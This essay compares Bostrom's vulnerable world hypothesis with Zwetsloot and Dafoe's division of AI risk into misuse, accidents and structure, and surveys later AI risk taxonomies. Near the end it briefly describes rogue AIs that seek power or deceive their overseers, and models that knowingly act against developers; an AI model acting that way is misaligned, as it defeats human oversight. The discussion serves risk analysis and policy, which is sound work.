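# Classifying technological risk by who holds dangerous capabilities or by what causes the harm

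## What does it mean to classify technological risk by capability or by cause?

Technological risk is the possibility that an invention, or the way people use it, will do harm. The harms range from a single car crash to a nuclear war, and researchers sort them into groups to think about many at once. They can classify a harm by capability, meaning which people or organisations, and how many, can cause it. They can also classify it by cause, meaning whether it comes from malice, a malfunction, or the situation in which people have to act. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, takes roughly the capability approach to dangerous technologies of every kind. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), by the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, takes roughly the causal approach to artificial intelligence (AI).

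### What a classification is for

People usually classify risks to help them decide what to do about them. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg drew up their categories by considering how each might affect policy, so they did not sort risks by the kind of natural process involved. A natural pandemic and an engineered one may attack the same organs and spread in the same way, but a government will probably need different policies to prevent each.

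Classification can also show that different dangers share a remedy. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks each catastrophe down into the vital system that fails, the way the failure spreads around the world, and the reason nobody prevented it. An asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war begin very differently, but all three could darken the sky and ruin harvests. Ways of producing food with little sunlight therefore look like a better investment when a planner considers the three together. Avin and colleagues also wanted their scheme to show which experts are needed for a given danger and which combinations of its categories nobody has studied.

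Classifying risks also helps to assign responsibility. The survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts to compare how responsible various groups are for each of 24 kinds of AI risk, and how vulnerable they are to it. The groups include developers of general-purpose AI and people who may never use an AI system. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that the prospect of being found culpable deters people from risky activities but also gives them a motive to hide what they have done, which can make the danger worse.

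*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind that Dafoe co-wrote, focuses mainly on remedies. It separates cases in which a human user has bad intent from cases in which the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's wishes. The paper makes this distinction because a company needs different tools to keep a criminal away from a model than to contain a model it cannot trust.

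In a risk classification, an axis is a single question asked about every risk, together with the possible answers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use two axes for the origin of a catastrophe. The first is the number of people needed to set it off, which can be none, few or many, with a blurred border between few and many somewhere around a hundred thousand to a million. The second is what those people know and want. They may not foresee the harm, may foresee it without intending it, or may intend it. A virus that escapes from a laboratory despite precautions and a virus that terrorists release match on the first axis but differ on the second. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort AI risks by cause and severity, but they do not think any single classification is best. The choice depends on what the user has to decide.

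### Two schemes from 2019

Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked whether civilization can survive everything it might invent. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world greatly changes how it governs itself. He sorts vulnerabilities into four types by asking who could cause the harm and whether they would. The danger can come from bad luck, from a few people with destructive motives, from powerful actors with reasons to take terrible risks, or from very many people who each do a little damage. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He offers the concepts mainly to help people think about surveillance and global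 governance.

The hypothesis refers to a particular state of the world, which Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. It has three features:

1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
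2. Limited global governance. The world has no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motivations. There are a great many actors, both individuals and states, with a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Many of them act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

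Bostrom's term "semi-anarchic" refers to governments' incomplete control over individuals as well as the absence of a world government. He points out that murders still happen in well-run countries whose governments try hard to prevent them. A society can tolerate that level of failure while murderers have knives and guns, but it might not be able to if they had much deadlier weapons.

Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as an event at least as destructive as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world economic output that lasts for over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15% is about 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15% or less, and most of the loss was recovered within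 a few years. The threshold is still far below human extinction. Bostrom chose it because he wanted outcomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. For example, even someone who distrusts government surveillance might accept more of it to prevent the destruction of whole regions.

Three terms from economics recur in both schemes. An incentive is anything that makes an action worthwhile to someone, such as money, status or convenience. An externality is an effect of an action that falls on people other than the person who chose it. A coordination failure occurs when each party does what suits it best, given what the others are doing, and all end up worse off than if they had agreed to act differently. Burning coal involves all three. The owner of a power station has an incentive to burn it because it is cheap. The warming is an externality because most of it falls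 on others. Countries that would all gain from cutting emissions together may fail to do so because each would rather leave the cost to the rest.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe had a more immediate concern, which was that the national AI plans governments were then drawing up would consider too narrow a range of problems and solutions. Analysts mostly divided the dangers of AI into misuse, where people use a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories attribute the harm to a person or a machine. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which arises from the incentives and surroundings that shape AI and that AI shapes in turn. Below, "the triad" refers to these three categories.

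The two schemes differ in scope. Bostrom counts scientific ideas, institutional designs and even ideologies as technology, along with machines, but his typology covers only harms at the scale of civilization. The triad applies only to AI, but to harms of any size. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples range from a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a person to nuclear war. Cloning an executive's voice to steal money, a kind of fraud that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) documents, is misuse under the triad but too small in scale for Bostrom's typology. A physics experiment that destroyed the planet would fit Bostrom's typology, but the triad would cover it only if AI played a part. The two schemes overlap only where AI could help cause devastation on Bostrom's scale, so a fair comparison has to focus on those cases.

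### One pathogen under both schemes

Suppose an AI model helps someone design a pathogen by proposing changes to a virus's genome, explaining the laboratory steps and finding the errors when an experiment fails. Under the triad, the classification depends mainly on the person's intent. If they intended to kill people, the case is misuse, regardless of how many people the pathogen could kill or how many people in the world could have made it.

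For Bostrom, one malicious user does not settle the matter. The relevant category is the Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. What counts is the overlap between the people who are able to cause the harm and the people who are willing to. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the part of the residual that no punishment would deter. A rough calculation with exactly one in a million shows how much the number of able people matters. If *N* people can make the pathogen, and a share *p* of people are willing to use it, the chance that at least one of the able is also willing is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a thousand able specialists, that chance is about 0.1%. With a million it is 63%, and with ten million it is a near certainty, with about ten willing people to be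 expected. (The sum assumes that willingness and ability are unrelated. They may well not be, since someone bent on mass murder might train for it.)

The test depends on destructiveness as well as ease of use, because a more destructive technology needs fewer successful uses to do the same damage. Bostrom compares two imaginary inventions that would each take a semi-skilled team of five a year to make. If the team produced one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not be vulnerable in his sense. A biological agent that could kill billions after a single release would make the world vulnerable.

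Classification by capability can also change over time. Bostrom expects that some dangerous technologies will at first be hard to use and need specialised equipment. For several years, the only people able to use one might work in a single type of biology laboratory, where closer screening of job applicants would noticeably reduce the risk. A malicious release would be misuse throughout, but the world may acquire a Type-1 vulnerability as the methods become easier and spread.

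Experts disagree about how much AI has already increased the number of people with dangerous capabilities. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) says that more capable AI lowers the barriers to some high-risk activities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at finding faults in virology laboratory procedures, and that researchers have used a biological AI model to generate the genome of a heavily modified virus, though it infects bacteria, not people. But some experts argue that the need to obtain equipment and regulated materials, and to carry out difficult procedures by hand, would still stop most novices. It is unclear whether AI mainly helps novices or mainly makes existing experts more efficient.

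*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), the largest public randomized trial on this point, studied 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This supports the doubters, at least for the mid-2025 models it covered. AI companies have since become more cautious about what their systems can do. In its safety documentation for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of the company's two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the lower level concerns significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make and deploy known weapons, while the assessment for the higher level depends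 on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers.

Anthropic's levels are thus partly about capability distribution, or who gains the power to do harm. Neither level amounts to a Type-1 vulnerability. A known weapon could be a grave danger if many more people had it and still kill far less than 15% of humanity, and if only experts can make a worse weapon, there may never be one who is willing to.

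### Why the triad does not sort by intent alone

Bostrom sorts risks by capability but also considers motives, since he asks "would they?" Zwetsloot and Dafoe's triad sorts by intent and immediate cause only in the categories of accident and misuse, which they took from others and found inadequate. The common summary that Bostrom sorts by capability while Zwetsloot and Dafoe sort by intent and immediate cause is therefore a little too simple about Bostrom and more seriously wrong about the triad.

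Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the categories of misuse and accident both tend to focus "only on the last step in a causal chain". A policymaker who looks only at that step will think of ethical guidelines for engineers, bans on obviously dangerous products and punishment for the guilty, and may miss chances to act earlier. Their example is the railways of 1914. On one well-known account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start and widen the First World War. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but if this account is right, they contributed to the war even though nobody misused them and the trains ran as intended.

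The structural category covers such cases, in which changing any one agent's behaviour would leave the risk much as it was. It concerns the conditions in which people make decisions, which may also contribute to accidents and misuse. In the pathogen example, the attacker's malice makes the event misuse, but the event would also have a structural cause if the developer had released the model before testing it properly, for fear of losing ground to a competitor. Shah and colleagues accept this kind of overlap, stating that their four areas of risk, which include misuse and structural risk, are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. Grey and Segerie instead list competitive races separately from their causal categories, as "risk amplifiers" that make harms of every category more likely and more severe.

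## How does the vulnerable world hypothesis sort dangerous technologies?

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Most balls drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial. Some are grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mix of good and bad. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has not drawn one yet, and he attributes this to luck rather than care. He adds that for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, European ships and weapons were arguably a black ball that someone else had drawn.

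The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact wording, devastation is "extremely likely" only if the world stays in the semi-anarchic default condition, so the hypothesis could be true and civilization could still survive if people changed how they govern the world in time. Bostrom also writes of "a set of capabilities", which leaves room for a danger that comes from several inventions together. A vulnerability opens when someone discovers the dangerous method and closes when someone finds an affordable defence, or when society has regressed so far that nobody can use the method any more.

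Two questions do most of the sorting in Bostrom's typology: how many actors have the capability, and how ordinary a motive would lead them to use it harmfully. (Type-0, in which devastation comes from bad luck, needs no harmful motive at all.)

### Many people with a rare motive

Bostrom's main example is based on the history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process behind both reactors and atomic bombs. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. The energy itself is cheap, and in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) estimates that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost around $50,000 at wholesale prices. Bostrom asks what would have happened if atomic energy had been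 easy to release, for example by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard cannot keep the secret for long. To persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, and that spreads the idea. The government could close every physics department, but scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It could try to confiscate glass, metal and batteries, but they are everywhere. Before long, people would start to destroy cities out of nihilism, for revenge, to extort money or just to see what would happen. In Bostrom's more optimistic version, the survivors live under constant surveillance without electricity or glass. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

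In Bostrom's model case of a Type-1 vulnerability, one person with a home-made bomb could ruin a city but not a civilization. The scenario threatens civilization because hundreds of people would probably each ruin a city, without needing to know about one another or plan together.

The expected number of attackers is the number of capable people multiplied by the share who are willing. Suppose again that one person in a million is willing. If 80 million people, or about 1% of the world's population, could build the weapon, there would be about 80 attackers. If only 100,000 specialists could build it, the expected number would be 0.1, or about a 10% chance of at least one attacker. People are equally malicious in both cases, so the difference comes only from how many of them have the capability.

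Whether 80 attackers could devastate civilization depends on how much damage each can do. If each killed a million people, the toll would be 80 million, or about 1% of humanity, far short of Bostrom's threshold of 15%. They would reach the threshold if each killed 15 million. Bostrom therefore counts a technology as a Type-1 vulnerability if it makes moderate harm extremely easy to cause or extreme harm moderately easy to cause. The table shows how quickly the required number of capable people falls as the weapon becomes more destructive.

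| Deaths per attack | Attacks needed to kill 15% of humanity | Capable people needed to supply that many attackers, if one in a million is willing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | 1.2 billion |
| 10 million | 120 | 120 million |
| 100 million | 12 | 12 million |
| 1.2 billion or more | 1 | 1 million |

These figures assume that every attacker strikes once and succeeds, and that no two attacks kill the same people. Real plots often fail, so the true requirements would be higher. The table still shows why Bostrom treats the small nuclear bomb and the pathogen differently, although each would take a team of five a year to make. The bomb would kill too few people per attack to appear in the table, while the pathogen belongs in the bottom row. Bostrom expects civilization would last only a few years if such a pathogen were possible. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the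 terrorist group Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and would probably have used them.

The table leaves out time, but people who do not attack this year may do so later. The physician John Sotos included time in a model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). He supposes that *E* individuals, groups or states can each end civilization, and that each has a probability *P* of doing so in any given year. The chance that civilization survives for *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts *E* at roughly two, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology, he counted about 180,000 scientists who had each published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015.

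If each of those scientists had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilization-ending plague, the median lifespan of civilization would be 3.8 years, according to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). But an attacker might need staff and expensive equipment as well as scientific knowledge. If only 2,755 organisations or individuals were capable, each with the same yearly chance, the median would rise to 251 years.

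The lower figure is a warning about a possible future, not a forecast. Sotos uses the 180,000 authors as a stand-in for people who could exploit a technique that nobody has yet described. If they had all been able to do so since the end of 2015, civilization would have had about a 14% chance of lasting until the end of 2026. Its survival is therefore some evidence that they cannot, or that each person's yearly chance of using such a technique is well below one in a million. The model also assumes that the actors decide independently, that the first use always ends civilization, and that *E* and *P* stay constant. The average chance would not matter if even one person learned the technique in order to use it.

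### Why reducing the number of willing people helps so little

Bostrom thinks that reducing the number of people with terrible motives, already few, would do surprisingly little to reduce the danger. He estimates that halving this group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%.

Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. One technology might require a single person, and another might require several hundred people in different cities. Bostrom suggests spreading the probability roughly evenly over orders of magnitude, which statisticians call a log-uniform prior. On this assumption, a technology is as likely to require between 1 and 10 attackers as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000.

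Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the required number of attackers lies between half the old residual and the whole of it. If fewer are required, enough attackers remain, and if more are required, there were never enough. The range always spans a factor of two, or about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the plausible numbers of required attackers span three orders of magnitude, halving the residual removes 0.3/3, or 10%, of the risk, and if they span six, it removes 5%. Bostrom does not spell out this calculation, but it reproduces his estimate.

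The world's actual population gives a figure inside that range. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, it has about 8,000 members. The numbers from 1 to 8,000 span 3.9 orders of magnitude, so halving the residual to 4,000 would remove about 8% of the risk. Even reforming 99% of these people, leaving 80, would remove only about half of it.

The conclusion is much weaker when few people have the capability. With 100,000 specialists, halving the share willing to attack from one in a million to one in two million cuts the chance of at least one attacker from about 10% to about 5%. Bostrom accepts this, which is why he sees some value in screening laboratory staff while a technology is still hard to use. His estimate also depends heavily on the log-uniform prior, which he offers only as a reasonable starting point. Halving the residual would prevent most of the disasters if most dangerous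 technologies required several thousand attackers, but hardly any if most required only one.

### Few people with an ordinary motive

A technology can also be dangerous because it gives normal people a reason to do something terrible. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built enough nuclear weapons to devastate civilization, peaking at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Many strategists think the situation became more stable in the mid-1960s, when both sides had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, meaning that each could still retaliate after a surprise attack. Submarines were particularly useful because an attacker could not expect to find and sink them all. Before then, American war plans had leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis.

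Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a much wider area than it actually can, and nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond. Whichever side struck first would survive fairly well, or at least believe it would, and the other would be destroyed. For a war to start, each government would only have to fear that the other was about to attack and know that the other had the same fear, even if neither hated the other or wanted a war.

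In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Very few actors are involved. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, for example, and if each had a one-in-a-million chance of starting a nuclear war, Bostrom would not be very alarmed. But the incentives could make the chance far higher for any normal government. If two rivals each had an independent 10% chance of striking during a crisis, the chance that at least one would strike would be 19%.

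Changing people's motives looks more promising here than for Type-1. Two superpowers that trusted each other as much as Finland and Sweden do would have little reason to strike first, even if they could safely. Bostrom thinks making powerful states more peaceful would be hard, but easier than reforming nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual. He also notes that the scenario is not entirely imaginary, since better sensors, drones and AI are making it easier to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons, a particular worry for states with small arsenals.

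### Very many people with an ordinary motive

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors have incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom calls his example "worse global warming". When he wrote, typical forecasts were for 3°C to 4.5°C of warming by 2100 without significant action. He imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, in which the same emissions would cause 15°C or 20°C of warming. He adds that fossil fuels might have been cheaper and more abundant, clean energy harder to develop, and deliberate cooling of the planet impossible.

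A climate that sensitive might have prevented complex life from evolving, because the air held about ten times as much carbon dioxide during the Cambrian period as it does today. Bostrom therefore suggests a version closer to reality, involving chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer and are also powerful greenhouse gases. Industry could have found far more uses for them than it did, and their effect on the climate could have been severe but delayed.

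In either version, no single driver or factory owner could devastate civilization, and none of them would have to want that outcome for it to happen. To show how weak the incentive could be, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it part of their annual income, but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He thinks it plausible that a saving of less than 1% would be enough to tempt half of humanity, which is less than $400 for someone who earns $40,000 a year. If four billion people took the action, each would have to cause an average of only 0.3 deaths to reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

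Bostrom bases this guess on how little most people give to global charities. He acknowledges that this is fairly weak evidence, because people might give up much more to avoid causing harm than to relieve harm they did not cause. But even doubling people's altruism would have a limited effect. If it took 2% of their income to tempt them instead of 1%, the change would prevent disaster only where the private gain lay between those two figures. Governments can sometimes succeed where individual restraint would not, as when they agreed to phase out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol.

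Type-1 and Type-2b both involve large numbers of people, but "capability" means something different in each. Each person can do enormous damage in Type-1, while in Type-2b each can only add a little to a shared problem, so the world is in danger only if a large proportion of them do. Bostrom has no type for the remaining combination, in which few actors have the capability and only an unusual motive would lead them to use it. The nine nuclear states roughly fit this combination if each has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a war.

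### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

Bostrom does not argue that his hypothesis is true, so critics have mostly questioned how plausible it is and whether it addresses the right question. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post responding to Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable to small groups. Many people in the technology industry were warning that it was, citing guns, bombs, germs, computer hacking and financial crashes, but Hanson had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them.

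He later added two remarks in support. The writer Kevin Kelly had claimed in 2012 that one person working alone cannot kill more people today than they could have 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. He had looked at an index of how lethal different weapons are in theory, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

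This is a good objection to anyone who claims that the trend is already visible, but a weaker one to Bostrom, who, as Hanson recognises, does not claim that the world is vulnerable. In the "easy nukes" scenario, a graph of the damage done by individuals would have looked flat until someone built the first bomb. Measuring particular capabilities still helps in judging how close the danger is. On AI and biology, the laboratory trial with 153 novices supports Hanson, at least for the models of mid-2025.

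Hanson also warned that "bad cases make bad law". He thinks people may reason badly about policy if they focus on extreme and unlikely scenarios, because some of these call for more governance, others call for less, and the two kinds are very hard to weigh against each other. Bostrom would probably accept part of this, since he presents his argument as one consideration among many and says almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger governance.

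*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the urn metaphor because, if every draw is independent, no invention can make another safer. But better vaccines and protective equipment could make an engineered pathogen much less dangerous. If every black ball has such an antidote, the essay argues, it may be safer for more people to draw balls, and to draw them faster. An antidote would then be more likely to appear before the danger or alongside it, and a late one would arrive sooner.

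Bostrom had already made some of these changes to the metaphor. He suggests that some of the balls might be tied together, so that drawing one pulls out several, and that a ball's texture might give a clue to its colour. He also proposes speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The remaining disagreement is about whether antidotes exist and whether they would arrive in time. Bostrom thinks there may be no technology that can protect people from nuclear weapons. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, adds that society often defends itself through coordinated responses, which are only as fast as the institutions involved. If so, faster research would bring new dangers sooner, but not those defences.

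*The Fragile World Hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) suggests that a certain kind of complexity can make a society so fragile that the fragility itself becomes a source of catastrophic risk. This danger is hard to picture as a ball from the urn. Manheim also argues that catastrophes with a single, easily imagined cause get more attention than those that come from many interacting failures.

### From "whether" to "how vulnerable"

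In 2023, Nielsen named the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if they govern themselves no better than they do now. He deliberately did not define it as the negation of Bostrom's hypothesis, because he wanted a position that was interesting in its own right. He sees the two hypotheses as points on a continuum, so someone who thinks the urn is about as likely as not to contain a black ball would accept neither.

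Bostrom's and Nielsen's hypotheses can also both be true, because they refer to different degrees of harm. Bostrom's requires only devastation, such as the death of 15% of humanity, while Nielsen's concerns the extinction of civilization. A technology that was almost certain to kill a fifth of the world's population would confirm Bostrom's hypothesis, but civilization might well survive it.

Nielsen thinks many enthusiasts for technology take a friendly world for granted. One argument for a friendly world is that if some simple process could destroy a planet, it would already have happened by chance on Earth. He replies that even billions of years of chance have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter. People who understand how matter works can search for the dangerous arrangements directly.

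To show how a world might be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants have never seen a fire. But with a little oxygen and an intense spark, someone could ignite the magnesium, which burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and keep burning with the oxygen released. The fire would then spread across the sands. The idea would seem absurd to the inhabitants until they understood a good deal of chemistry, after which anyone could start the fire. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. If the chemistry works, his example shows that such a planet is possible, but not how likely a similar vulnerability is on Earth.

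The hypothesis is hard to settle because it covers every technology that people might ever develop, and they cannot test them all. Nielsen notes that even if someone invented a cheap device and destroyed civilization with it, this would not prove that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. People therefore rely on intuition, which he finds depends heavily on their training. A physicist or chemist who knows how often simple rules have had shocking consequences may take the hypothesis more seriously than an economist does.

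By 2026 Nielsen had concluded that it was better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the hypothesis is true or false. Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe had used "How vulnerable is the world?" as an essay title in 2021, according to the bibliography in LessWrong's *vulnerable world hypothesis*. The answer changes over time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not have wiped out humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, although maintaining the threat took a sizeable share of the world's resources. Nielsen thinks that in 2026 bioengineering has put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors, at much lower cost. Hanson wanted data for claims like this last one, and Nielsen himself says that biologists disagree about how soon AI will be able to design viruses.

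His question has practical advantages. A policy that reduces the number of capable people, the share who are willing or the damage each can do makes the world less vulnerable, even if nobody ever learns whether Bostrom's hypothesis is true. For example, a vaccine that halved the deaths from an engineered pathogen would count as progress. But a spectrum has no built-in threshold like Bostrom's, so people who accept it would still have to decide how much vulnerability is too much.

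## How does the division into accidents, misuse and structure sort AI risks?

Misuse and accidents were already the usual categories of AI risk when Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about them in 2019. The clearest cases of misuse involve malice, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples were faked videos for political disruption and drones that could act as moving bombs. Their example of an accident was a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

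Each category had its own experts and remedies. People who worried about misuse looked to fields like biotechnology, where useful knowledge can also help someone make a weapon, and discussed whether reviewers should check sensitive AI research before publication. People who worried about accidents looked to engineers and machine learning scientists to make AI systems more interpretable, so that humans have some insight into how an algorithm behaves, and more robust, so that errors and unfamiliar conditions do not cause catastrophic failure.

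Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to keep the accident and misuse approaches and add a structural one. They called it a perspective, and it can apply to the same events as the other two.

### Which change would prevent the harm?

People using each perspective look for a different change that might have prevented the harm. For misuse, they imagine that a malicious person had different motives or incentives, or could not get the technology. For accidents, they imagine a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. In both cases, a change in one agent's behaviour would make the harm much less likely. The structural perspective rests on the assumption that, in many situations, such a change would not have this effect. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

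Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice because an engineer skipped a round of tests. If a more careful engineer would have run them, it makes sense to treat the case as an accident. But perhaps the managers would have overruled anyone who insisted on the tests, because a rival was about to launch a similar product. Replacing the engineer would then change little, and replacing the managers might not help much if the company's investors wanted the same thing.

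The test is a matter of degree, and it depends partly on how many agents there are. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a particular disaster. The chance that at least one causes it is about 41%, and making one company perfectly safe lowers that only to about 34%. Most of the risk remains, even if the companies are simply careless and nothing is pushing them to be. With competition, the total risk might not fall at all, because the safe company could lose customers to the other four, which might take more risks as they grow.

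Taken literally, the test even covers some crimes. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, every attack would be misuse, but with about 80 people willing to attack, arresting one would barely reduce the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would probably accept this, because one of their structural questions is whether a technology creates dangerous capabilities that could easily spread. This question brings the triad close to Bostrom's concern with how many people have such capabilities.

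### How AI and its environment affect each other

In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of structural influence, AI can change the environment in which people make decisions, and that environment can change how people build and use AI.

AI can change the environment in ways that put pressure on even competent, well-meaning people to make risky choices. Nuclear deterrence is the best-known example, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss hacking. States already have reasons to break into one another's networks before a crisis begins. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, those reasons become stronger, and a crisis could escalate faster. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's economic examples, AI could create monopolies if it favours big companies, put people out of work if it makes machines a better investment than employees, and erode privacy if it makes personal data easier to collect and sell. All of this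 could happen without any AI system malfunctioning or anyone obviously misusing one.

The environment affects AI when pressure from bosses, competitors or enemies leads people to accept dangers they know about, as in the 2018 Uber crash. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents but thought the United States might adopt them anyway if its adversaries did so first and could then operate "at machine speed". Militaries might all take this risk even if each would prefer that none of them did.

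The two kinds of influence can also reinforce each other. A military that adopts faster weapons changes the situation of its rivals, who may then deploy their own systems before testing them properly.

Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change such incentives through regulation and legal liability. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest obstacle to this is usually regulators' lack of resources and competence. Changing incentives between countries is harder because no authority stands above them all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted historians and social scientists to join the discussion of AI policy, since many of them study how wars, segregation and climate change can arise even when nobody wants them.

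### What later classifications changed

Later writers mostly kept the misuse category and rearranged the other two. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) used four categories, based on whether the cause of the risk is intentional, structural, accidental or internal. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published another version in 2025, as did Grey and Segerie, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains a further one. The table shows roughly how the categories correspond.

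| Classification | Harm that people intend | Harm from what AI systems do unintentionally or against instructions | Harm from wider conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Misuse | Accidents | Structure |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Malicious use | Organizational risks; rogue AIs | AI race |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Misuse | Misalignment; mistakes | Structural risks |
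| Grey and Segerie, 2025 | Misuse | Misalignment | Systemic risks |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |

The last column groups together the views that differ most. Hendrycks and colleagues focused on competition, which can push companies and armies to deploy unsafe AI or hand over control to it. They expected the same competition to lead to mass unemployment and dependence on AI. Grey and Segerie in effect separated what AI does to society from what society does to AI. They classed harms such as concentrated power and people's inability to tell truth from fiction as systemic risks, and most of the social influences on AI, such as competitive pressure and corporate indifference, as "risk amplifiers".

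The *International AI Safety Report 2026* follows a similar pattern. Its systemic risks come from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and it covers two of them, effects on the labour market and effects on people's ability to make their own choices. It discusses competitive pressure elsewhere, as one of the reasons AI risks are hard to manage, so someone who reads only the chapter on systemic risks could miss half of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structure. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models. An AI-assisted pathogen could therefore be a systemic risk under the Act but malicious use in the report.

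### How "accident" split in two

In 2019 the typical AI accident was a self-driving car that failed to recognize what was in front of it. Researchers also worried about a system that interprets its situation correctly but pursues something its developers do not want. The word "accident" covered both because the people involved intend no harm.

In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues had already separated organizational risks from rogue AIs. Organizational risks resemble the disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. For example, a company with a poor safety culture might leak a dangerous model or suppress its employees' concerns. Rogue AIs are systems that humans cannot control, perhaps because they pursue a flawed goal to an extreme, seek power or deceive their overseers. This division moved attention from the individual engineer to the whole organization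 and to the AI system's own goals.

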